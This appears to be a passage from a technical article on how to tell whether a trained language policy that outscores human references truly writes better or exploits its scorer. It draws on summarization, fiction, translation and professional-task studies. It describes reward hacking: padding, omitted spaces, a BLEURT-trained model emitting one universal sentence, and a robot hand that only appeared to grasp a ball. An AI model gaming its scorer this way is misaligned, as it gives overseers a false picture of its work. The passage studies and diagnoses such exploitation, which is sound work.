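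Averages can hide exploitation that affects few prompts. Suppose a policy exploits the scorer on 10% of prompts, where the scorer predicts a 98% win rate but readers prefer the policy's response only 20% of the time, and the predicted and actual win rates match on the rest. The overall shortfall is about 8 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 200 votes. Grouping the prompts by reference gap and comparing predicted and actual win rates within each group would make the problem obvious, provided that the exploited prompts have unusually large gaps. The developer can also collect extra votes where the gaps are largest, as long as the overall win rate weights each group by its share of all prompts.

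A reader who sees only one policy response beside one human response can't tell whether the policy repeats itself. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line. A reader who saw one of them beside a human story might well choose it. An audit should therefore also show readers a batch of the policy's responses together.

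The audit also can't detect a fault that the readers share with the scorer. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. It fooled the people who judged the videos, and votes from similar people would have matched the reward model's prediction. Using readers who have the time and knowledge to check facts is a partial safeguard.

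### Why one calibration curve does not fit every policy

Collecting votes for every checkpoint is expensive. A developer could instead collect them only for early checkpoints, plot a calibration curve of observed win rate against score, and use the curve to estimate win rates for later ones. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same quality whichever policy wrote the text.

In machine translation, the same metric score can correspond to different human ratings depending on which system produced the translation. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) used data from a 2023 competition in which experts marked the errors in translations by many systems. The experts' ratings start at 0 for a flawless translation and become more negative with each error. XCOMET agreed with these ratings better than any other automatic metric.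 Yet for Chinese-to-English translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7, the average human rating was −5.2 for one system and −10.2 for another.

von Däniken and colleagues fitted one curve to the ratings of all 15 systems together, and used it to predict each system's average human rating from its XCOMET scores. The difference between the predicted and the actual average shows how much the metric flatters a system:

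| System | Average XCOMET score | Predicted human rating | Actual human rating | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | 0.889 | −2.92 | −2.10 | −0.82 |
| ONLINE-A | 0.856 | −3.81 | −3.79 | −0.03 |
| ONLINE-M | 0.820 | −4.91 | −5.43 | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | 0.831 | −4.58 | −6.57 | +2.00 |

People rated NLLB-Greedy the worst of all the systems, but XCOMET placed it above three others, including ONLINE-M. The paper measures system dependence by taking the difference between XCOMET's rating and the human rating for each system, then subtracting the smallest difference from the largest. The result here is 2.8 points, which is a lot given that the human ratings of all 15 systems span only 4.5 points.

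Von Däniken and colleagues checked whether chance could explain this by repeatedly splitting the ratings of a single system in half and treating each half as a separate system. For Chinese, no metric exceeded 1.14 points in this test, whereas every metric exceeded 1.5 across real systems. The result was the same for Hebrew. For translations into German, which had fewer ratings, the two ranges overlapped for some metrics.

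Noise alone can make a metric system-dependent, even if the metric favours no particular style. Any noisy metric would tend to overrate bad systems and underrate good ones, because a bad system's high scores are more often due to noise. The table fits this pattern. Whether the cause is noise or style, a curve drawn from several systems will be wrong for a system that is unusually good or bad.

For a policy in training, the error is likely to be in the dangerous direction, overstating the win rate. Each checkpoint is in effect a new system that differs from earlier ones mainly in having more of whatever the scorer rewards. If that includes padding, a score that once indicated a good summary now indicates a padded one. A curve from early checkpoints would then overstate the win rate most for the policies that exploit the scorer most. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which predicted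 and observed preferences matched well at first but diverged once the prediction passed about 0.8.

Scores can still reduce the number of votes needed if the correction comes from the same checkpoint. Von Däniken and colleagues point to a method by Chaganty and colleagues that combines human and automatic ratings of a single system without inheriting the metric's bias. In its simplest form, the developer takes the predicted win rate on all 400 prompts and subtracts the amount by which the predicted win rate exceeds the actual one on the 200 prompts that have votes. This estimate is more precise than the votes alone if the scores closely follow the votes for this policy. Otherwise, the scores may only add noise, and the developer should rely on the votes.

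## Results above the human reference that reflected better text

A policy can also outscore people because it writes better than they do. In several experiments, readers preferred a policy's text to human references. The policy's lead was usually largest against text people posted online for free, and it tended to shrink when researchers paid for better references.

### Reddit summaries

In the clearest early case, from Stiennon and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate those summaries won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did best, at about 70%.

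Part of this lead came from length, because labellers liked longer summaries. OpenAI reports that the larger policy's win rate falls from 70% to 65% after adjusting for length, which removes about a quarter of its lead in log-odds. When labellers rated single summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of this policy's summaries, 23% of the users' and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size. The policy improved most over imitation in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary contains.

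These labellers worked more carefully than casual readers would. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguous wording. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. In these comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

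The comparison still favoured the policy, which had learned from tens of thousands of earlier choices by such labellers, while the Reddit users had never seen the labellers' instructions. OpenAI concluded that its policies had probably not reached human level, since better writers could have produced better references.

In OpenAI's overoptimization experiment, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human references. A developer who treated any policy scoring above the 95th percentile of those references as suspect would have flagged the best policy.

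The policy also did well on news articles, although it had never trained on news summaries. Labellers gave its summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for references almost twice as long. OpenAI rates the policy higher after adjusting for length, but this is weak evidence. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so the adjustment extrapolates their quality to about 314 characters, a length the policy hardly ever produced.

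### News summaries by paid writers

The news study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much of a model's lead can come from poor references. On five-point scales, crowdworkers rated InstructGPT's summaries about 0.7 points higher on coherence and almost a full point higher on relevance than the references that came with the two news datasets. Compared with the freelancers' new summaries, InstructGPT's scored 0.1 points lower on coherence and 0.1 points higher on relevance.

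Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries each, without knowing which summary came from the model, and could call a tie. Overall, they preferred the model's and the freelancers' summaries equally. Zhang and colleagues had expected the freelancers' paraphrasing to fit more facts into the same number of words, but annotators found the more heavily paraphrased summary more informative only 51.1% of the time.

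The result was even, but the annotators disagreed a lot. Their agreement on overall preference was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some tended to prefer the model's summaries and others the freelancers'. One annotator had also written summaries for the project, paraphrasing heavily like the other writers, yet preferred InstructGPT's more literal summaries 57% of the time. With only 100 pairs this could be chance, but it suggests that people don't always prefer the style they write in.

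Later models may write summaries that are better than the human references. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on newly built datasets that the models had not trained on. It reports that their summaries were more fluent and factual than the human references, especially on specialized and uncommon summarization tasks.

### Answers and conversations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser and answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by contractors, who used the same browser to research and write answers. They then generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on comparisons between answers.

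Labellers preferred these answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to Reddit's top-voted answers 69% of the time, but the two comparisons used different procedures. In the comparison with the contractors, both sets of answers cited sources, and the labellers followed detailed instructions that closely matched those given to the contractors. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations and hired new labellers, who got only brief instructions.

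Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% from the comparison with contractors more meaningful than the Reddit result. Many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers. Reddit users also write in a recognizable style, so the judges may have guessed which answer was which. The judges had no sources to check in that comparison. In the one with contractors, they could mark each claim as supported or unsupported by the cited passages, and didn't have to research the subject.

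A model that outperforms humans on typical questions may not do so on harder ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's answers were true 75% of the time, below human performance.

Anthropic's comparison with professional writers is a more doubtful case. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company hired freelancers with good reviews and a record of successful writing work, and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Two policies then answered the same prompts. Anthropic generated 17 responses per prompt and used the one its reward model ranked in the middle, so the result reflects typical responses rather than the best ones.

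Crowdworkers preferred responses from the policy trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers' responses 56% of the time, and responses from the policy trained only to be helpful 51% of the time, so their votes support at most a narrow lead for the policies. The reward model also usually scored the policies' responses higher, but Anthropic's researchers warn that this "may largely reflect overfitting" of the policies to the reward model.

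The prompts made that lead easier to get. The writers invented them, and the researchers considered many of them easy and not very realistic. One prompt asked for everything the assistant knew about fracking. The writer's answer began by admitting they didn't know exactly how fracking works, then gave a statistic the researchers thought arguably misleading. The policy explained the process and set out both sides of the debate. Preferring the policy's answer seems reasonable, but it is little evidence of how the policy would compare with someone who knew the subject.

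### Fiction

A stronger test uses writers trained for the task. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, and paid them $75 per passage with no time limit. Each passage imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors in at most 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, including 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and details of what the passage should contain.

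The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions. The training data excluded the original passages that the writing assignments were based on.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers. They chose between a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which. The study reports the results as odds ratios, which can mislead. An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds like eight votes to one, but it compares the odds of choosing the machine passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine passage 74% of the time, those odds are 2.85 and 0.35, and their ratio is about 8. Converted to win rates, the results are as follows:

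| Readers | Question | Machine wins when prompted | Machine wins when fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| College-educated readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| College-educated readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Whether the prompted models wrote better than people therefore depended on who judged the writing. A scorer that ranked the models above people would agree with general readers but be badly wrong by the experts' standards. The experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did about the quality of prompted passages, with agreement of 0.41 compared with 0.08, again on a scale where 0 is chance.

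In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons that the experts and an earlier group of 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and specific devices such as imagery. Chakrabarty and Dhillon put the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI at 82.7%, higher than the 73% implied by the odds ratio. They probably counted the majority verdict on each pair, since 124 of the 150 pairs is 82.7%.

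Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features experts dislike, such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those the detector rated as more machine-like, and fine-tuning greatly weakened this link.

The experts' judgment of quality is the least certain of the fine-tuning results. Its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 63%, and it is based on only 30 machine passages, each compared with three human ones. The model had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers got 20 samples. The writers were imitating another author's style in a short passage, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would compare with their own fiction.

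Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of the more than 86,000 people who took a blind quiz in The New York Times preferred the AI passages. In literary translation, however, readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*).

### Professional work

In the available studies, models had not outperformed experienced professionals working in their own field. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. The people who supplied the tasks and the human answers averaged 14 years of experience, and a task took about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled answers to 220 of the tasks and spent over an hour on each comparison.

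The graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human work 47.6% of the time. This figure counts ties as wins, whereas Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, so it can't be compared directly with WebGPT's 56%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. The graders may also have recognized some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

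The models did worst on plain text, the format closest to what ordinary reward models score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, while Claude won 45 to 48% on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs. The plain-text tasks also came from different occupations than the others, so the format may not be the cause. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly, so current models probably do better.

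*EuroExec* (2026) tested newer models on decisions that European executives face. It counted a task as solved if the answer met at least 60% of a checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a rubric. The best models solved about half of the tasks, and human experts solved over 90%. Human evaluators gave Anthropic's Fable 5 an average rubric score of 4.14, while a language-model judge gave it 4.54. The evaluators and the judge both found that it met just over 60% of the checklist, but a developer who relied on the judge would have overestimated its rubric score. Because answers were scored against a fixed standard rather than compared in pairs, these results don't give a win rate.

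### What the confirmed leads had in common

The quality of the references explains much of this pattern. Nakano and colleagues' system led Reddit users by 19 points but paid contractors by only 6. InstructGPT had a clear lead over scraped news references but none over freelancers. The main exception is the fine-tuned fiction models, which beat trained writers who had no time limit.

Judges could also check most of what mattered. A Reddit post fits on one screen, so a labeller can see whether a summary invents a detail or leaves out the main point. Nakano and colleagues made longer answers checkable by requiring sources. Fiction readers have fewer facts to verify, which leaves more room for taste and may be why the two groups of readers disagreed so strongly.

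Length did not explain the leads over the human reference in the Reddit summaries, the news summaries or the fiction. Researchers controlled length in both sets of summaries and set a shared upper limit for the fiction.

Finally, the policies had not been optimized very far against their reward models. The two final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their starting models, while an overoptimized policy from the same project reached 250. Choosing the best of 64 answers, as WebGPT did, corresponds to a divergence of only about 3.2. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted people's preferences well for answers chosen this way, but Nakano and colleagues found it less reliable after reinforcement learning.

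### Why judging is easier than writing

A policy that starts by imitating people can surpass them because people can recognize a better answer than they would have written, without having to explain how to write it. Suppose a model imitates its demonstrators so well that its answers vary in quality exactly as theirs do. It writes four answers to each question, and a scorer whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality picks the one it rates highest. If quality follows a bell curve, the chosen answer is on average half a standard deviation better than a typical human one, at about the 70th percentile of human answers.

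Nakano and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and to the contractors' answers 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply that a single answer from the imitation model would have beaten the contractors' only about 37% of the time. Selection therefore improved the model's answers from worse than the contractors' to slightly better.

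A model trained only to imitate people can occasionally outperform them, even without selection. People sometimes write poor answers, and a model that reliably gives a typical answer avoids the worst of these. Nakano and colleagues mention this possibility, though they wouldn't expect imitation alone to produce answers that are preferred more than 50% of the time. The fiction models were trained on acclaimed authors' books and then compared with other writers, so they could win by imitating people who wrote better than the reference writers.

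Combining many judgments also helps. In the Reddit project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can average out individual mistakes in a similar way. This is difficult to do with whole texts, because combining two decent summaries doesn't produce a better one.

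Judging isn't always much faster than writing. Nakano and colleagues' contractors took about 15 minutes to write an answer and 10 to compare two, while in GDPval the work took seven hours and grading it took a little over one. The main advantage of judging is that it requires less skill than writing, but researchers have not fully tested how large this advantage is. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons and could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries. Their result therefore doesn't show that comparisons would have beaten better demonstrations at the same cost.

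The advantage disappears when judges can't tell which answer is better. One of Anthropic's prompts asked where the word "gaol" comes from. The writer and the policy both gave confident, plausible histories, but the policy's contained mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. A policy trained on such votes can win judges' votes without doing the task better, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

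## Results above the human reference that did not reflect better text

Machine-written text can also outscore human text that readers like better. Sometimes this happens because training has taught the policy to exploit the scorer, as in Huang and colleagues' overoptimized run, where the policy left out the spaces between words. But a scorer can also misjudge text that nobody optimized for it. Much of the evidence comes from translation, where researchers have long compared machines with professional translators.

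### Novels in translation

Ferstler and colleagues used about the first 8,000 words of each of 15 novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. All had professional English translations from 2025 or 2026, which made it less likely that the models had trained on them. To produce the machine translations, they combined two coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents wrote guidelines on tone and terminology, translated the text in pieces, then reviewed and revised the result. Subscriptions for the whole experiment cost $400.

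Fifteen avid readers judged two novels each, and every novel had two readers. They read one version of each excerpt without interruption, as they would a published book, and then the other. For each novel, one reader started with the human version and the other with the machine version. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, marked good and bad phrases, and chose the better version of each passage.

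Readers chose the human passage 522 times out of 772, or 68%. This preference was still significant after the researchers allowed for repeated judgments by the same readers about the same books. After reading the full excerpts, readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance (p = 0.15). The automatic metrics all gave the machine translations better average scores:

| Metric | Human | Machine | Better scores are | Correlation with readers' choices |
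|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA | 0.920 | 0.996 | Higher | −0.12 |
| COMETKiwi, by paragraph | 0.722 | 0.760 | Higher | −0.32 |
| MetricX-QE, by passage | 8.66 | 8.35 | Lower | −0.08 |
| MetricX-QE, by paragraph | 5.67 | 5.18 | Lower | −0.22 |

COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. LiTransProQA uses a language model (here Gemini 3.1 Pro) to answer questions about a literary translation. All three compare the translation with the original text and don't need a human reference. The MetricX-QE differences are small on a scale from 0 to 25, but the negative correlations show that none of the metrics could have been used to pick the passages readers preferred.

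The readers saw only the English, so they judged something different from what the metrics measured. The machine versions may have followed the originals more closely without the readers knowing. In one Polish novel, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator wrote of "when your legs won't do what they're told to". The first may well be closer to the Polish, but the reader who quoted both found the second much easier and more natural. If these metrics are meant to measure how well a novel reads in English, they scored the wrong version higher.

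In the translation pipeline, an agent used a modified version of the LiTransProQA questionnaire to review each piece and send weak ones back for revision. The machine text was therefore partly optimized for this scorer, which may help explain its LiTransProQA score of 0.996. COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE had no role in the pipeline but still gave the machine text better scores than the human reference.

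After reading both versions, readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, barely better than chance. In 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Because they so often guessed wrong, a bias toward text they thought was human can't have helped the real human translations much.

The results also varied by book. Readers chose the machine's passages 4% of the time for one novel and 88% of the time for *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession*, where both readers favored the machine. A developer would have been wrong to assume that the published translation of *Hooked* was the better text.

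The quality of the machine's text varied more within books. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine passages and 12% of the human ones.

English was probably a favorable case for the machine. In a small follow-up with two books translated into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers chose the human passage in 103 of 111 comparisons, and four of the five correctly identified the machine.

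### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity on news. To test for parity, Microsoft had bilingual crowdworkers rate single sentences, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the system's translations and professional ones. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) instead describes the claim as based on metrics such as BLEU, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

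Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators. The translators had no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Readers of single sentences can't see some errors, such as a person's name being spelled differently from one sentence to the next. Toral and colleagues found that much of the Chinese test text had itself been translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler, and the human translations were better on articles originally written in Chinese.

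Downie and Moorkens report that Läubli and colleagues found in 2020 that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors, which Microsoft's own researchers had also noted. The parity claim was based on human ratings, not a metric's predictions, so human votes can also mislead if the voters see too little text or lack the skill to judge it.

Since then, the best evidence has come from WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. For some language pairs, experts mark errors in both the human reference and the systems' output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the reference ranked first in five of six such pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In the 2024 English-to-German comparison, the two human references came sixth and ninth out of 19.

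Errors in the references partly explain this. Experts marked at least one error in 19 to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. But a high error rate didn't always mean a low rank. The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first, because the machine translations were worse.

WMT then made its test harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a method for selecting difficult texts, which the systems received as whole documents of several paragraphs. According to Localazy, a translation software company, human translations reached the top group in 6 of the 15 language pairs that people evaluated.

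*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 2026 human ratings and found that translations people wrote from scratch again ranked first overall. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked second when every document counted equally and eighth when every segment did. The two rankings differed because a software document could contain up to 37 segments, while a spoken one was a single segment.

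The 2026 result doesn't mean that machine translation had become worse, because most of the documents came with a video or screenshots, and annotators judged the translations against them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 out of 100 on these documents and 88.6 on documents with text alone. Human translators scored about 83 on both spoken documents and the rest. These averages cover different documents and languages, so they don't show whether people or machines translate plain text better, but they do suggest that people do better mainly when the text alone isn't enough to translate from.

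### Accuracy and fluency

A claim of parity also depends on how much each kind of quality counts. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, or RATE, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators judge English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. They compared a human reference with the seven top-rated systems, marked errors on a five-point severity scale, and gave accuracy and fluency separate scores from 1 to 100.

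Two systems beat the human translation on accuracy, but none beat it on fluency. The table shows the human translation's rank out of eight under five ways of scoring the same annotations.

| Measure | Human | Dubformer | Claude 3.5 | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 3 |
| Fluency | 87.1 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| Average of accuracy and fluency | 83.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 1 |
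| Total severity of errors (lower is better) | 12.2 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 2 |
| 5 points per major error, 1 per minor (lower is better) | 9.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 3 |

The human translation ranks first, second or third depending on the formula, although the texts and judges are the same. In a weighted average, Dubformer overtakes the human translator once accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight, and Claude 3.5 does so at about 84%. A weight as high as 84% might be justified for a safety manual but probably not for a novel.

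Any scorer that gives a single number has to trade off accuracy against prose quality, and in a reward model that trade-off is hidden in the weights. A policy could score above the human reference because it is more accurate, even though its prose is worse. That would fit the literary study, where the most frequent complaint about the machine translations was about sentence structure, which came up in 15 of 30 readings.

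A hurried evaluation can also produce apparent parity by missing most of the errors. The original WMT annotators took a median of 34 seconds per segment for each system and marked 0.65 errors, while the professionals took more than six minutes and marked 4.66. On these texts, the WMT ratings put seven of the eight translations in one group with no significant differences, whereas the professionals' average ratings separated the same eight into seven groups.

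The study covers one language pair and systems from 2024, so it can't show whether current models still translate less fluently than people. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the seven and did worse than the human translation on both accuracy and fluency.

### Good human translations with low scores

FACET, a language-model judge that looks for errors without a human reference, produced rankings that differed sharply from people's at WMT's 2026 competition. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that, averaged across language pairs, FACET ranked machine translations corrected by people at 1.3 and translations written from scratch at only 13.3. The paper suggests that corrected translations may be more polished, or that FACET may favor text that keeps the structure of the original and penalize translators who depart from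 it.

The paper left the question to the official human evaluation, which ranked translations from scratch first. That ranking makes the second explanation more plausible, although the evaluation didn't test it directly. FACET also shows that a scorer can underrate one kind of human text while rating another very highly.

The disagreement is even clearer on texts that people chose because machines translate them badly. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 of these for the *Last Translation Benchmark*. Each contributor supplied a text, a correct translation, and rules describing the mistakes to avoid. One text is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Leading models used a feminine word for the nurses in Czech, although the men's record shows that they are men.

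For a sample of 317 examples, 22 annotators rated the human translation and six machine translations, at first without seeing the rules. The last column below gives the average from a version of COMET that uses no reference, over the benchmark's evaluation set:

| Translation | Human rating | COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 66.5 |
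| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 69.8 |

COMET's order is nearly the reverse of the human one, and the two match on only two of the 21 pairs in the table. COMET also scored the human translations below those of all 29 models in the full benchmark, including many that people didn't rate.

The benchmark exaggerates human translations' lead over machine translations, because contributors could submit an example only if most of the machine translations failed and their own passed. Its results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary text. But COMET was not used to choose the examples, and a useful metric should still recognize a correct translation of a hard sentence.

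Zouhar and colleagues then gave language models the rules before they translated. The share of translations that passed every rule, as judged by a language model, rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The models had fixed specific, serious mistakes, but the average MetricX-QE score, converted to a scale on which higher is better, fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

A scorer without a reference will rate the wrong translation as good unless it detects that the nurses are men. Giving it the human translation as a reference would help it find the mistake, but then it could no longer score the human translation fairly. The version of COMET that uses a reference gave the human translations 94.0 because it compared each one with itself.

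### Older cases

An early example comes from image captioning. The metric CIDEr compares a caption with several people's captions of the same picture and gives more weight to shared phrases that are rare in captions of other pictures. To score human performance, researchers compare one person's caption with the others. *Show and Tell*, by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, describes a 2015 captioning challenge in which Google's system scored 0.943 and people scored 0.854. But judges considered Google's caption at least as good as a human one only 27% of the time, compared with 64% for captions by another person.

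Google's system had learned to imitate human captions, not to maximize CIDEr. It tended to write the most typical description of a scene, which shares a few words with everyone's. Suppose most people write "a dog on a beach" and one writes "a wet terrier guarding its stick". The terrier caption could be the best, but it would get a low score for using different words. Later systems trained directly on CIDEr scored much higher, and some learned to end captions mid-phrase, after a word such as "a" or "with".

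ROUGE has a similar weakness on long answers. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer tested it on questions from the Reddit forum that WebGPT later used. Two kinds of useless answer, one that repeated the question and one copied from an unrelated question, scored close to real human answers. Two good answers to an open question may share little beyond everyday words such as "the" and "because", and a long irrelevant answer contains many of those too. A ROUGE score slightly above the human level is therefore almost no evidence of a better answer.

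BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, failed in a different way. It scores a translation by comparing it with a human reference, and it worked reasonably well on ordinary translations. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it as the reward for training a translation model. The model wrote several candidates for each sentence, and training made those with higher BLEURT scores more likely. Eventually the model produced the same sentence whatever the source text was, and BLEURT still gave it a high score.

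No normal translation system would write that sentence, so evaluating existing systems would not have revealed the flaw. Adding the usual training objective, which rewards the model for reproducing human translations word by word, made this collapse less likely.

### Exploited and mistaken scorers

BLEURT's universal sentence is a clear case of exploitation, because the high-scoring text appeared only after training against BLEURT. CIDEr's 2015 result came from a scorer that was mistaken without being exploited. The language-model judges that preferred machine-written sections of academic papers to the published ones were also mistaken, and Li and colleagues found this preference before they had trained anything on those judgments. Machine text can score above the human reference in either case, so a higher score alone is not evidence of exploitation.

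If training exploited the scorer, an earlier checkpoint may be sound, and limiting the reward could prevent the problem next time. If the scorer was inaccurate from the start, going back to an earlier checkpoint won't help, because that checkpoint's score is wrong too. The developer has to correct or replace the scorer, or they might discard a good policy.

Selecting outputs by their scores can exploit a metric's flaws even when no model is trained on those scores. To create substitute references for WMT's 2026 competition, Kanojia and colleagues collected up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents. They ranked the candidates with MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi, without human references, and kept the one with the best average rank. In 145 cases, the selected translation was in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, 51 ended up with a Russian translation.

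The wrong-language outputs were usually fluent translations into a related or neighboring language with much more training data. The metrics rated their fluency and barely penalized the wrong language. Even one such translation among 26 candidates could be selected. Choosing the candidate that agreed most with the other top candidates reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because several candidates sometimes made the same mistake. Subtracting a penalty whenever a language-identification program detected the wrong language removed these errors and barely lowered the MetricX score.

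That fixed the obvious failure but left a less visible one. The final selection relied on MetricX, and human annotators later rated the selected translations. The table covers the four models that supplied most of the selected translations. The metric scores are averages over all of a model's candidates for the rated documents, while the human ratings cover only the selected ones.

| Model | MetricX score (lower is better) | Human rating (out of 100) |
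|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

TranslateGemma had the best metric score, but people rated its selected translations about 25 points below those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Document difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since other systems did about equally well on both sets of documents. Selection could explain part of it, because a translation is more likely to be selected when the metric overrates it. Kanojia and colleagues also warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same family of metrics. If so, exploitation of the metric began before selection, and it can't be distinguished from ordinary metric error in these results.

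Outside systems are hard to compare on automatic scores because their developers may have used the scorer without saying so. At WMT in 2024, one system that chose its outputs with COMET ranked first on automatic scores but not consistently with human judges. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes this as hill-climbing on the metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favor systems that select their outputs this way.

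Training a policy against a mistaken scorer can easily exploit the scorer's mistakes. The version of COMET that ranked Google Translate above the human translators already overrated some kinds of bad translation before anyone trained on those examples. A policy trained against it would probably learn to produce more of these translations, and its lead over the human reference would combine the scorer's original error with whatever training had added.

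## Finding out why a policy outscored the human reference

A trained policy can outscore people because the references are weak, because the scorer is biased against human writing, because the policy writes better, or because it exploits the scorer. A win-rate shortfall shows that the scorer exaggerates the policy's lead, but not why. The right response depends on the cause, so the developer needs further tests. The table gives what each explanation predicts, where "lead" means how far the policy scores above the human text:

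| Explanation | Stronger references | Matched length and format | Independent scorer | Blind expert comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak references | Lead shrinks a lot | Lead stays | Lead stays | Experts choose the policy's text over the old references but not the stronger ones |
| Scorer bias against human text | Lead stays or even grows | Lead shrinks if the bias concerns length or format | Lead disappears, unless both scorers share the bias | Experts choose the policy's text less often than the scorer predicts |
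| Better policy text | Lead shrinks somewhat | Lead stays | Lead stays | Experts choose the policy's text about as often as the scorer predicts |
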